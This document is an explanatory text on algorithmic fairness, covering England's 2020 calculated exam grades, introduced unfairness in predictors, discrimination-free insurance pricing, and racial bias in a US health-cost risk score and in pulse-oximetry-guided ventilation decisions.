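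Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers' grades, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Overall, results still rose slightly compared with 2019, and the size of the rise varied with the type of school.

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
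| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |

Class size probably explains part of this pattern, since independent schools tend to teach small classes and colleges large ones. The contrast between independent schools and comprehensives depends on the measure. The share of top grades rose by more than twice as many points at independent schools as at comprehensives, but by about a tenth of its 2019 level in both. At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools, 2.5 points compared with 2.3. Colleges did worse than both on all these measures.

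Ofqual also compared the 2020 results of different groups of students with those from 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Across the 30 subjects it examined, the share of grades at A or above rose from 24.7% to 25.5% for white students and from 16.4% to 17.7% for Black students, so the gap narrowed from 8.3 percentage points to 7.8. This comparison tests for introduced unfairness, meaning a gap that is larger in the predictions than in past outcomes, but it could not show whether the earlier gap was fair. Ofqual had expected the method to preserve the existing relationship between schools' results and the make-up of their student bodies, as long as that make-up stayed stable.

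### Removing the school

Everitt and colleagues propose removing high school from their grade predictor's inputs. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears.

For North and South, the best remaining prediction is 66 for everyone. This removes the gap between the groups' predictions but raises the mean squared error by 24, because the prediction is on average 4 points too low for the 60% of students who attended North and 6 points too high for the 40% who attended South (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24). Actual grades still average 68 in one group and 64 in the other. If the university used the predictions to offer extra teaching, it could no longer target students from South.

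Removing the school also makes race informative about grades. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor would then use race if it gained access to it, directly or through correlated inputs. The table shows the results when the developer replaces the school with the student's race or neighbourhood. In this example, 90% of group 0 live in one of two neighbourhoods and 90% of group 1 live in the other. Among students of the same race, neighbourhood is unrelated to school.

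| Input | Average prediction, group 0 | Average prediction, group 1 | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 68 | 64 | 0 |
| None | 66 | 66 | 24 |
| Race | 68 | 64 | 20 |
| Neighbourhood | 67.3 | 64.7 | 21.4 |

Using race restores the whole gap but only a sixth of the lost accuracy, and the prediction for a group 1 student from North is now 64 instead of 70. Using neighbourhood restores almost two thirds of the gap. If race influences where people live, then race again has a response incentive, but now it also has value of information, so the predictor fails even the combined test of Carey and colleagues.

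Removing the school from a model's inputs can create unfairness. Suppose the university also knows applicants' school-leaving exam scores, and that North's teaching adds 10 points to those scores but makes no difference to university grades. The best predictor subtracts 10 points from the scores of North's pupils. This cancels the effect of North's teaching, so race does not influence the prediction through the school. If the developer removes the school, North's pupils, two thirds of whom belong to group 0, keep their extra 10 points.

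Ofqual withdrew England's calculated 2020 grades, which used each school's record, within days of their release. *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020), the rules that bind exam boards, included the change by 20 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student's final grade was the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

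The performance of earlier students at a school then no longer lowered any student's grade below the teachers' assessment, but grades became less comparable with other years and between schools. The final share of results at A or above must have been at least 37.7%, the share the teachers' grades alone would have produced, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Students at schools that had graded strictly were also at a disadvantage relative to those at schools that had graded generously.

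The research that Ofqual reviewed suggests that teachers overpredict grades more for students from some ethnic minorities and for disadvantaged students in general, but that among high achievers they overpredict less for disadvantaged students. Ofqual describes the evidence as incomplete.

A school's past results still influenced some grades. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 teaching staff and learned that some schools had given teachers these results as a starting point for their grades, while others had adjusted teachers' grades afterwards to bring them closer to past results.

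## Hiring tests and predictions more unequal than their training outcomes

Ofqual checked its calculated grades for introduced unfairness, which can arise even when a model learns from fair records. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* and worked out when training for accuracy produces it.

Their simplest measure is the *introduced total variation*, which compares the size of the group gap in the predictions with its size in the outcomes:

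ITV = |TV(Ŷ)| − |TV(Y)|

A positive value means the model widened the gap, and a negative value means it narrowed the gap. For the lender in the first example, the gap in average scores was 4.6 percentage points narrower than the gap in repayment, but the gap in approvals was 7 points wider.

### The hiring test

An employer trains a model to predict which job applicants will pass a hiring test. The model's only input is the applicant's degree, which is either maths or statistics. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and among the women the shares are reversed. The pass rate is 51% for maths graduates and 49% for statistics graduates, regardless of sex. As a result, 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

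The model's predictions depend on its loss function, the formula for the error that training minimizes. Zero-one loss counts wrong answers. To minimize it, the model must predict a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate, because each of these predictions is right slightly more often than not. Overall, the predictions are right only 51% of the time, but the model predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women. This gap of 0.6 is fifty times as large as the gap in the outcomes, and the introduced total variation is 0.588.

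With squared error, the best prediction for each applicant is the pass rate for their degree, 0.51 or 0.49. The average prediction is 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, so the gap stays at 0.012.

If the model had satisfied equalized odds, its predictions could not have been more unequal than the outcomes. Ashurst and colleagues prove that when the outcome is pass or fail and a model satisfies equalized odds, the gap in predictions equals the gap in outcomes multiplied by a factor of at most 1. This factor is the difference between the average prediction for people who pass and the average for people who fail.

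Predictive parity offers no such protection. For pass-or-fail predictions, it makes the outcome gap equal to the prediction gap multiplied by a number no larger than 1, so a model that satisfies it can widen a gap but never narrow one. Under zero-one loss, 51% of the applicants whom the hiring model predicts will pass do so, and 49% of those it predicts will fail also pass. These rates are the same for men and women, so the model satisfies predictive parity even though its prediction gap is 0.6 and the outcome gap is only 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

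### Reading the risk from a causal diagram

Ashurst and colleagues give two criteria for whether a diagram allows a model in which every optimal predictor widens the gap. Both use the idea of a requisite input, as in the university grades example. An input is requisite if it may still improve the prediction when all the others are known.

- *For loss functions in general*, the diagram allows this if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to the protected attribute, meaning that at least one path between them is open.
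- *For P-admissible loss functions*, two further conditions are necessary. The attribute must not be an input, and it must be d-connected to the model's accuracy when all the inputs are fixed. A loss function is P-admissible if the best prediction is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. Squared error qualifies, and so does cross-entropy, a common loss function for predicted probabilities.

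The general criterion has a simple rationale. If no useful input is associated with the attribute, an optimal predictor can ignore the useless ones, and its average prediction is then the same in both groups, so the gap in predictions cannot exceed the gap in outcomes. If one is, Ashurst and colleagues can always choose probabilities that make every optimal predictor widen the gap, often in the same way as in the hiring test.

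The reason for the P-admissible criterion takes one line of algebra, in which E stands for an average:

E(Ŷ | A = a) = E(E(Y | inputs) | A = a) = E(E(Y | inputs, A = a) | A = a) = E(Y | A = a)

If every step holds, each group's average prediction equals its average outcome, so the gap between groups is the same in the predictions as in the outcomes. Only the middle step can fail. It requires members of group *a* with certain inputs to have the same average outcome as everyone with those inputs, which can be false only if the attribute has value of information. Race had none in the grades example, so the predictions reproduced the gap in grades exactly.

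When the protected attribute is an input to the model, the middle step always holds, so there is no incentive to widen the total gap if the loss function is P-admissible. Unawareness is the opposite approach, in which the attribute is withheld from the model.

A gap does not always widen when a criterion is met. To measure how often it does, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable causal models for each criterion. Of the models that met the general criterion, 20% had an introduced total variation above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Of those that met the P-admissible criterion, 16% did so under a P-admissible loss. Because the probabilities in these models were also random, the results show that the effect can occur without specially chosen probabilities, but they do not estimate how often it occurs in practice. Real predictive models may also be far from optimal, and a poorly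 trained one can widen a gap for other reasons.

### A biased music test

Squared error was enough to prevent introduced unfairness in the hiring test, but it is not enough in an example that Ashurst and colleagues adapt from Chiappa and Isaac. In the example, a music school wants to predict who will pass the test at the end of a course, using a model whose only input is the result of an initial test.

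```
Sex -----------> Initial test
Aptitude ------> Initial test
Aptitude ------> Final test
Initial test --> Predicted result
```

There are as many women as men, and half of each group has high musical aptitude. In the final test, which is fair, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of people with low aptitude pass, so 50% of each sex passes. The initial test is biased because all men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of each sex passes. Overall, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test.

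Under zero-one loss, the model predicts that whoever passed the initial test will pass the final one, which creates a gap of 0.05 where the outcomes had none. The table gives the best predictions under squared error.

| | Model without sex | Model with sex: men | Model with sex: women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed the initial test | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |

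Without sex as an input, the average prediction is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women, so squared error still introduces a gap of 0.04. With sex as an input, both averages are exactly 0.5. Sex doesn't affect the final test, but it helps the model interpret the initial one, because no man who failed the initial test has high aptitude, whereas 9.5% of the women who failed it do. In the diagram, conditioning on the initial test opens the path sex → initial test ← aptitude → final test.

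Men and women can have the same average prediction even when equally able men and women get different ones. Ashurst and colleagues point out that women who passed the initial test get a slightly lower prediction once the model uses sex, and may think this unfair. The difference between men and women of the same aptitude is a larger problem. With sex as an input, the average prediction for people with high aptitude is 0.907 for men and 0.826 for women, a difference of 8 points that is almost the same as when the model did not use sex. The overall averages match only because women with low aptitude now get 0.174 on average and men with low aptitude 0.093. The model cannot distinguish the talented women who failed the initial test from the other women who failed it, so it raises the prediction for all of them a little.

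The correction also disappears if the school turns the predictions into yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts exactly those who passed the initial test, whether or not the model uses sex, and the 5-point gap returns. Ashurst and colleagues note that the school could avoid this by accepting each person with their predicted probability. The problem does not arise when the prediction is itself an amount, such as an insurance payout.

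*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a car insurance example with the same structure. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group.

Kusner and colleagues use a linear model in which preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and accidents are Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. Suppose α, β and γ all equal 1, the two groups are equally large, and U has a variance of 1. A regression on X alone then predicts 0.8X, so the average predictions for the two groups differ by 0.8, although their average accidents are the same. A regression on both X and A predicts X − A, which equals U. Adding A therefore corrects the prediction for each individual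 as well as on average, because aggressiveness can be calculated exactly from car preference and race. The music test result, by contrast, leaves aptitude uncertain.

This holds only if race has no influence on accidents. Kusner and colleagues show that if the protected attribute also affects the outcome, a regression that includes it passes that effect on to the predictions. Including the attribute stops a model from adding to the total gap, but the model still reproduces any gap already in the outcomes.

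### Two equally good degrees

Introduced unfairness can also occur along a single causal path while the total gap shrinks. Suppose a company trains a model to imitate the scores human reviewers give to résumés, with the applicant's degree as its only input. The reviewers consider maths and statistics equally valuable and start from a score of 5 for both, but then unfairly add a point for men and subtract a point for women. Half the applicants studied maths, 80% of them men, and the other half studied statistics, 80% of them women.

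Under squared error, the best prediction is the average score for each degree, which is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 for maths and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 for statistics. The model rates statistics lower because most people with statistics degrees are women, even though no reviewer rated the degree itself lower. The model predicts 4.4 for a man with a statistics degree, although the reviewers gave him a 6.

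Economists know this as omitted-variable bias. When a linear model leaves out the attribute, its coefficient on another input is

coefficient without A = coefficient with A + (effect of A) × (association of A with the input)

For the degrees, the coefficient should be 0, the effect of being a man is 2, and the share of men is 0.6 higher in maths than in statistics. The result is 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, the difference between 5.6 and 4.4. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) gives a similar calculation for 100 invented defendants. Among them, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. With race in the model, a record raises the predicted risk of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points. Without race, it raises the risk by 70.7 points. The difference is the 33-point effect of race multiplied by 0.505, which is how much higher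 the share of Black defendants is among people with a record than among people without one.

The introduced total variation does not detect this. The reviewers' scores differ by 2 points between men and women, and the model's average scores differ by only 0.72, so the measure is −1.28. Ashurst and colleagues therefore define a *path-specific introduced effect*. It uses the path-specific effect (PSE), which is the effect of the attribute along a chosen set of paths while all other paths stay at their baseline:

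PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

Sex has no effect on the outcomes through degree, because both degrees are worth 5. Moving from the men's mix of degrees to the women's lowers the average predicted score by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The path-specific introduced effect is therefore 0.72. The lender's model had a small effect of the same kind along the path through savings.

The reviewers' scores were unfair in this example, but the same problem can arise when scores are fair. Ashurst and colleagues suppose that the extra points reflect coding experience, which matters for the job and is more common among the men. A model given only the degree still scores statisticians lower because their field has many women. In this version, the company could solve the problem by giving the model each applicant's coding experience.

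This complicates judgements like the one about Berkeley, where people decided whether the path through department was fair. Someone can accept that reviewers may consider an applicant's degree without accepting the model's use of it, because the path through degree has a larger effect on the predictions than on the scores the model imitates. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that such an enlarged effect is a reason to treat a variable as a proxy. The definition of proxy discrimination by Kilbertus and colleagues gives no test for deciding which variables are proxies. Ashurst and colleagues' measure for a single path is harder to apply than the introduced total variation. An auditor can calculate the introduced total variation from records of the attribute, the outcome and the prediction, but usually needs the causal diagram, and sometimes the functions behind it, to measure the effect along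 one path.

Some training methods limit the effect of an attribute along paths that people consider unfair. Ashurst and colleagues warn that this can move the effect to a path that people consider fair. If the résumé model may use sex freely, it predicts 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, whatever their degree. If the company forbids any direct effect of sex on the score, the most accurate model is again the one that predicts 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The rule removes a direct effect of 2 points but creates an effect of 0.72 points through the degree, a path the company had approved. An auditor who checks only the forbidden path will pass the model.

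### Averaging out the attribute

One remedy is to use the attribute in training and remove it afterwards. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this for models that set prices or decide eligibility. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed essentially the same procedure for insurers, in a version that works with any statistical model.

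The developer first fits a model μ(w, a) that predicts the outcome from the permitted inputs and the attribute. For a new person with inputs *w*, the developer then calculates a prediction for each possible value of the attribute and averages them, using the shares of the groups in the whole population. Comparing this with the best prediction of a model that never sees the attribute shows what changes:

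Without the attribute: Σ μ(w, a) P(A = a | W = w)

Averaged: Σ μ(w, a) P(A = a)

Both formulas sum over the values of *a*. Leaving out the attribute gives each group a weight equal to its share among people with the same inputs, so the prediction depends on what can be inferred from the inputs about group membership. Averaging uses the same weights for everyone.

For the résumés, the fitted model predicts a score of 6 for men and 4 for women, whichever degree they have. Half the applicants are women, so the averaged score for both maths and statistics is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which removes the spurious difference between the degrees. The mean squared error rises from 0.64 to 1, but only because the model no longer reproduces the reviewers' preference for men.

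Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance records. Women make up 85% of the smokers but 45% of all customers, and they file claims more often than men.

| | Claims per customer, sex left out | Claims per customer, sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Averaging cuts the estimated effect of smoking from 0.053 to 0.016. The other 0.037 came from a difference between women and men that the insurer would have charged smokers for. If women had smoked less than men instead, leaving out sex would have made smoking look less risky than it is, and averaging would have raised its estimated effect.

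The method's averaged prices may not cover all claims. In this example, they cover 110.77 of the 112 that customers made. Lindholm and colleagues suggest spreading the shortfall over all customers or adjusting the weights, which here means counting women as 48.3% of customers. The method also requires predictions for combinations that may not exist. If one of the inputs is attendance at a girls' college, there are no data on what a man with that education would cost.

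An insurer must also collect the protected attribute to train the model, even though it can quote a price without knowing a new customer's group. Customers may object, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the approach to attributes available only in a privacy-protected form. US criminal justice agencies would have to change their practice too, since none of the eight commonly used prediction tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed includes race.

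Averaging does not equalize the groups' predicted risk. In Yang and Dobbie's example, the average predicted risk for Black defendants is 35 points higher than for white defendants when the model leaves out race, and 27 points higher after averaging. The remaining gap exists because more of the Black defendants have a criminal record. Using New York City pretrial data, Yang and Dobbie found that the method would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants in detention compared with commonly used algorithms. But if police bias has inflated the records of Black defendants, averaging does not correct them, and Yang and Dobbie write that they know of no systematic way to correct such errors in the inputs.

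### When the input itself is biased

The music test has this problem. After averaging, someone who passed the initial test gets a prediction of (0.907 + 0.903) / 2 = 0.905, and someone who failed gets (0.050 + 0.136) / 2 = 0.093. Women pass the initial test 5 percentage points less often than men, so their average prediction is 0.05 × 0.812 = 0.041 lower. Including sex as an input had removed this gap, but averaging restores it to the size it had when the model did not use sex.

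Averaging has different effects in the two examples because sex plays a different role in each. Sex directly affects the reviewers' scores, and averaging removes that effect. In the music example, sex does not affect the final test result. It helps predict that result only because failing the initial test predicts a different final result for a woman than for a man, and averaging removes the correction for this difference. Any rule that gives men and women with the same initial result the same prediction, and a higher one for a pass than for a fail, must rate women lower on average.

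In the red car example, averaging over race produces a larger gap between the groups' predictions than leaving race out. The regression on car preference X and race A predicts X − A, and replacing A with its average of 0.5 gives X − 0.5. The gap is then 1, compared with 0.8 when the insurer uses car preference alone.

Lindholm and colleagues' causal interpretation of their formula explains the difference. The averaged prediction is the average outcome if an intervention set the inputs to *w*, provided that the attribute influences the inputs and the outcome, the inputs influence the outcome, and there are no hidden common causes. Changing an applicant's degree would not alter the reviewers' scores, so both degrees correctly get a 5. Changing someone's initial music result would not alter their final result either, yet the averaged predictions for a pass and a fail differ by 0.81. The causal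 interpretation does not apply in the music example because aptitude is a hidden common cause of both results.

Lindholm and colleagues instead define a price as free of indirect discrimination if its calculation treats the attribute and the other inputs as independent. The averaged music predictions meet this definition despite the gap. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a related conflict, in which the attribute adds no information beyond the other inputs, yet the natural price violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

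*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends a check for proxies that has the same limitation. It is meant for insurers who must show New York's financial regulator that their variables do not stand in for a protected class. The insurer fits its model with and without the protected attribute and sees whether the coefficients on the other variables change. In the résumé example, adding sex moves the coefficient on degree from 1.2 to 0, so the check detects the proxy. In the music example, adding sex to a linear regression moves the coefficient on the initial test only from 0.810 to 0.812. An auditor would probably conclude that the initial test is not a proxy, even though it fails one in ten talented women and no talented men.

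## Health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need

The music school's final test was fair, so its model predicted what the school wanted to know. US health systems, however, have used software that predicts health-care costs to decide which patients need extra care. Their "high-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used scoring systems and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

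### The system and its patients

The system predicts a patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims. The claims data include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred the cases of those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

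The study used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured, 71.2% commercially and 28.8% through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial system in detail, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs and scores, as well as the patients' subsequent costs and medical records.

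Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20. Their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and their average costs were also higher ($8,442 against $7,540), so there is little sign of a problem in the average scores and costs alone.

### Calibrated for cost but not for health

Predictive parity for scores is usually called calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. The system was roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059.

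At the same risk score, Black patients were in worse health than white patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, they had 26.3% more chronic conditions (4.8 versus 3.8). Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, a difference that Obermeyer and colleagues associate with a 7.6% difference in mortality.

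The two results are consistent because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

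```
Race ------------> Access to care
Race ------------> Health
Health ----------> Medical cost
Access to care --> Medical cost
Health ----------> Past claims
Access to care --> Past claims
Past claims -----> Predicted cost
```

"Access to care" here means everything that affects how much care people receive at a given level of health. Even insured patients may lack transport or time off work. Race can also affect care during an appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The arrow from race to health represents upstream inequality.

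National data support the causal paths through access, though not equally for every group. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (Ou, He and colleagues, 2025) used a US survey of about 20,000 adults in each of two years. It estimated that Hispanic adults' typical spending in 2009 would have been 26.5% higher if they had been insured at the same rates as comparable white adults. For Black adults, insurance made no statistically significant difference that year, while equalizing income, education and employment would have raised spending by an estimated 4.5%. The measured mediators left part of the gap between white adults and each of the other groups unexplained.

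### Why accuracy and unawareness do not help

Suppose that each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly cost, and that poorer access to care reduces the cost of every Black patient by $1,800. A white patient with four conditions then costs $12,000, while Black patients who cost $12,000 have 4.6 conditions on average. A score calibrated for cost gives these patients the same value, so at every score Black patients have 0.6 more conditions on average. This difference is the $1,800 access gap divided by the $3,000 cost of one condition, and it does not depend on how precisely the model predicts. As long as the access gap exists, no score can be calibrated for both cost and health.

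Even without race as an input, the system can give lower scores to patients who received little treatment for their conditions. Its inputs include past claims, which record how much care each patient received. From these, a model can learn that people who had little treatment last year will probably have little this year. If the number of conditions were the only input, leaving out race would solve the problem, because equally ill patients would get equal scores. The model would merely overestimate what Black patients cost.

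A cost model may therefore improve if it has less information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) tests this on data that Obermeyer's team released. It compares how well a simple and a complex model, both trained to predict costs, identify patients who have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that when only a stand-in outcome is available, excluding predictors can make a tool both more accurate and more equitable. The data are synthetic, however, because the hospital's records are confidential.

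Adding race to the cost model would not help either, since the model could then subtract the full $1,800 from every Black patient's prediction. But adding race can help when a model predicts illness itself. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a disease risk model that uses family history, which is less completely reported for Black participants. Including race helped the model account for the incomplete records, as sex did in the music test, and raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

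### What changes with the outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to measure the effect on enrolment. They compared white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two whenever the white patient was healthier, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relies on how ill patients turned out to be, which isn't known when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% measures the disparity and does not forecast what a better model would achieve.

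In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, without using race, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

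| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only moderately in how much cost or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients almost doubles. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore consider the choice between them minor. Predicting cost was not unreasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But they save it mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable cost would have fit that purpose better than predicting total cost, and that change alone would have raised the share of Black patients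 by half.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had instead enrolled the same number of patients by choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer's team on a model that used the same inputs but predicted an index that combined health and cost. The new model reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the team was still working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on health measures for a future version.

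### What a better outcome requires

Changing the outcome that the model predicts works if the developer has a record that is closer to the real target and whose errors depend less on group membership. Chronic conditions are a closer measure of medical need than cost is, but they enter the record only when someone diagnoses them. Access to care can therefore distort this measure too, much as policing distorts re-arrest as a measure of crime.

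*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how often disease goes undiagnosed among 186,449 participants in UK Biobank. This health study tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among participants whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

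They then trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, and used each to choose 10% of the undiagnosed participants for testing. The models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with results in the diabetes range, 23% fewer for kidney disease and 29% fewer for anaemia. For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the non-white participants with diabetes-range results, while the one trained on blood results found 89%.

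The drawback of this improvement was that the second model selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the first. With either model, only about 3% of those selected had diabetes-range results. The blood test's accuracy may also differ by group. Jeong and colleagues note that South Asian and Black people can have higher values of HbA1c, the marker used for diabetes, at the same blood sugar level. This problem could also affect the diabetes comparison in the hospital study, but not its blood pressure results.

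Under-recording does not always affect the disadvantaged group more. Among participants who had joined with low haemoglobin but no anaemia diagnosis, doctors recorded anaemia within five years 14 percentage points more often in non-white than in white participants. Developers therefore have to check each condition separately instead of applying the same correction to all of them.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many examples a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. If this number differs greatly between high-risk Black and white patients, the outcome used to define high risk probably selects different kinds of patients in the two groups. In the health-cost data, the required sample sizes differed by a factor of about 1.4 when high risk was defined by total cost, but did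 not differ significantly when it was defined by chronic conditions. The method needed only 1,024 patients. However, similar sample sizes do not prove that an outcome measures need, because an outcome that was equally uninformative for everyone could produce the same result.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for an existing model. The developer names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not predict, then recalibrates the score for each outcome and compares the errors. The model passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one. A hospital could use this test to check whether its risk score predicts serious illness better than high spending. In Coston's example of an admissions model, the test established that the model predicted the intended outcomes better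 than gender, but could not establish the same for race. Such a failure is inconclusive because the test may have had too little data to detect a difference.

Choosing a better label than cost, such as illness, would not completely solve the problem, even if illness were recorded perfectly. A care programme should choose the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that the quantity of interest is often how ill patients would be under different circumstances, while the record shows how ill they actually were. For example, someone whose diabetes is under control only because of intensive treatment looks healthy in the data.

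### Blocking the path through access

The other repair keeps cost as the outcome but removes the effect of race that passes through access. The model then estimates what each patient's care would cost if they had the same access as white patients. In the invented example, the developer adds $1,800 to the expected cost of each Black patient, so patients with the same score are again equally ill.

To do this, the developer must know the size of the access effect. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated it from the hospital data as either $1,801 or $1,144, depending on how they measured health. If the larger figure is correct, a correction based on the smaller one would leave more than a third of the gap in place. Developers also usually have no direct measure of access. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) advises developers in this position to state how they think ethnicity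 affects access and how access affects costs, and to examine how much their results change under other assumptions.

The correction must also leave the path from race through health open. Blocking every path from race would equalize the two groups' average scores. Since Black patients already had the slightly higher average, this would lower their scores relative to white patients' scores, even though Black patients are sicker.

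Separating the two paths requires a good measure of health. A developer who has that measure for every patient could predict health directly, which is simpler and doesn't require estimating the effect of access. Constraining a path makes more sense when the outcome is a sound target for prediction but something that influences it is measured unequally.

### Pulse oximeters in critical care

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates blood oxygen saturation. It tends to overestimate saturation in patients with dark skin, so a dangerously low level can look acceptable. Doctors can measure saturation more accurately from an arterial blood sample, but they do so less often.

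Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked whether this error affects which patients doctors put on invasive ventilation, and for how long. The decisions were made by doctors and not by a model. The analysis divides the mediators into two sets. V contains the oximeter reading, the arterial measurement and the difference between them, while W contains other measurements after admission, such as laboratory results, temperature and breathing rate. Age, sex and earlier illnesses are confounders (Z). With A = 1 for Black patients and A = 0 for white patients, the effect through V is

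E(Y(1)) − E(Y(1, V(0, W(1))))

The second term describes a patient who is treated as Black and has the other measurements of a Black patient, but has the oximetry values that a white patient with those measurements would have. If the causal diagram is right, it can be calculated from records:

Σ E(Y | A = 1, w, v, z) P(v | A = 0, w, z) P(w | A = 1, z) P(z)

The sum runs over all values of *w*, *v* and *z*. From right to left, its terms use the background of all patients, the other measurements of Black patients with that background, the oximetry values of white patients with those measurements, and the average outcome of Black patients with all these values.

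The data came from eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States, and MIMIC-IV, which covers one hospital in Boston. Positive numbers mean more frequent or longer ventilation for Black patients.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect through V on the ventilation rate | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| Effect through V on the duration of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

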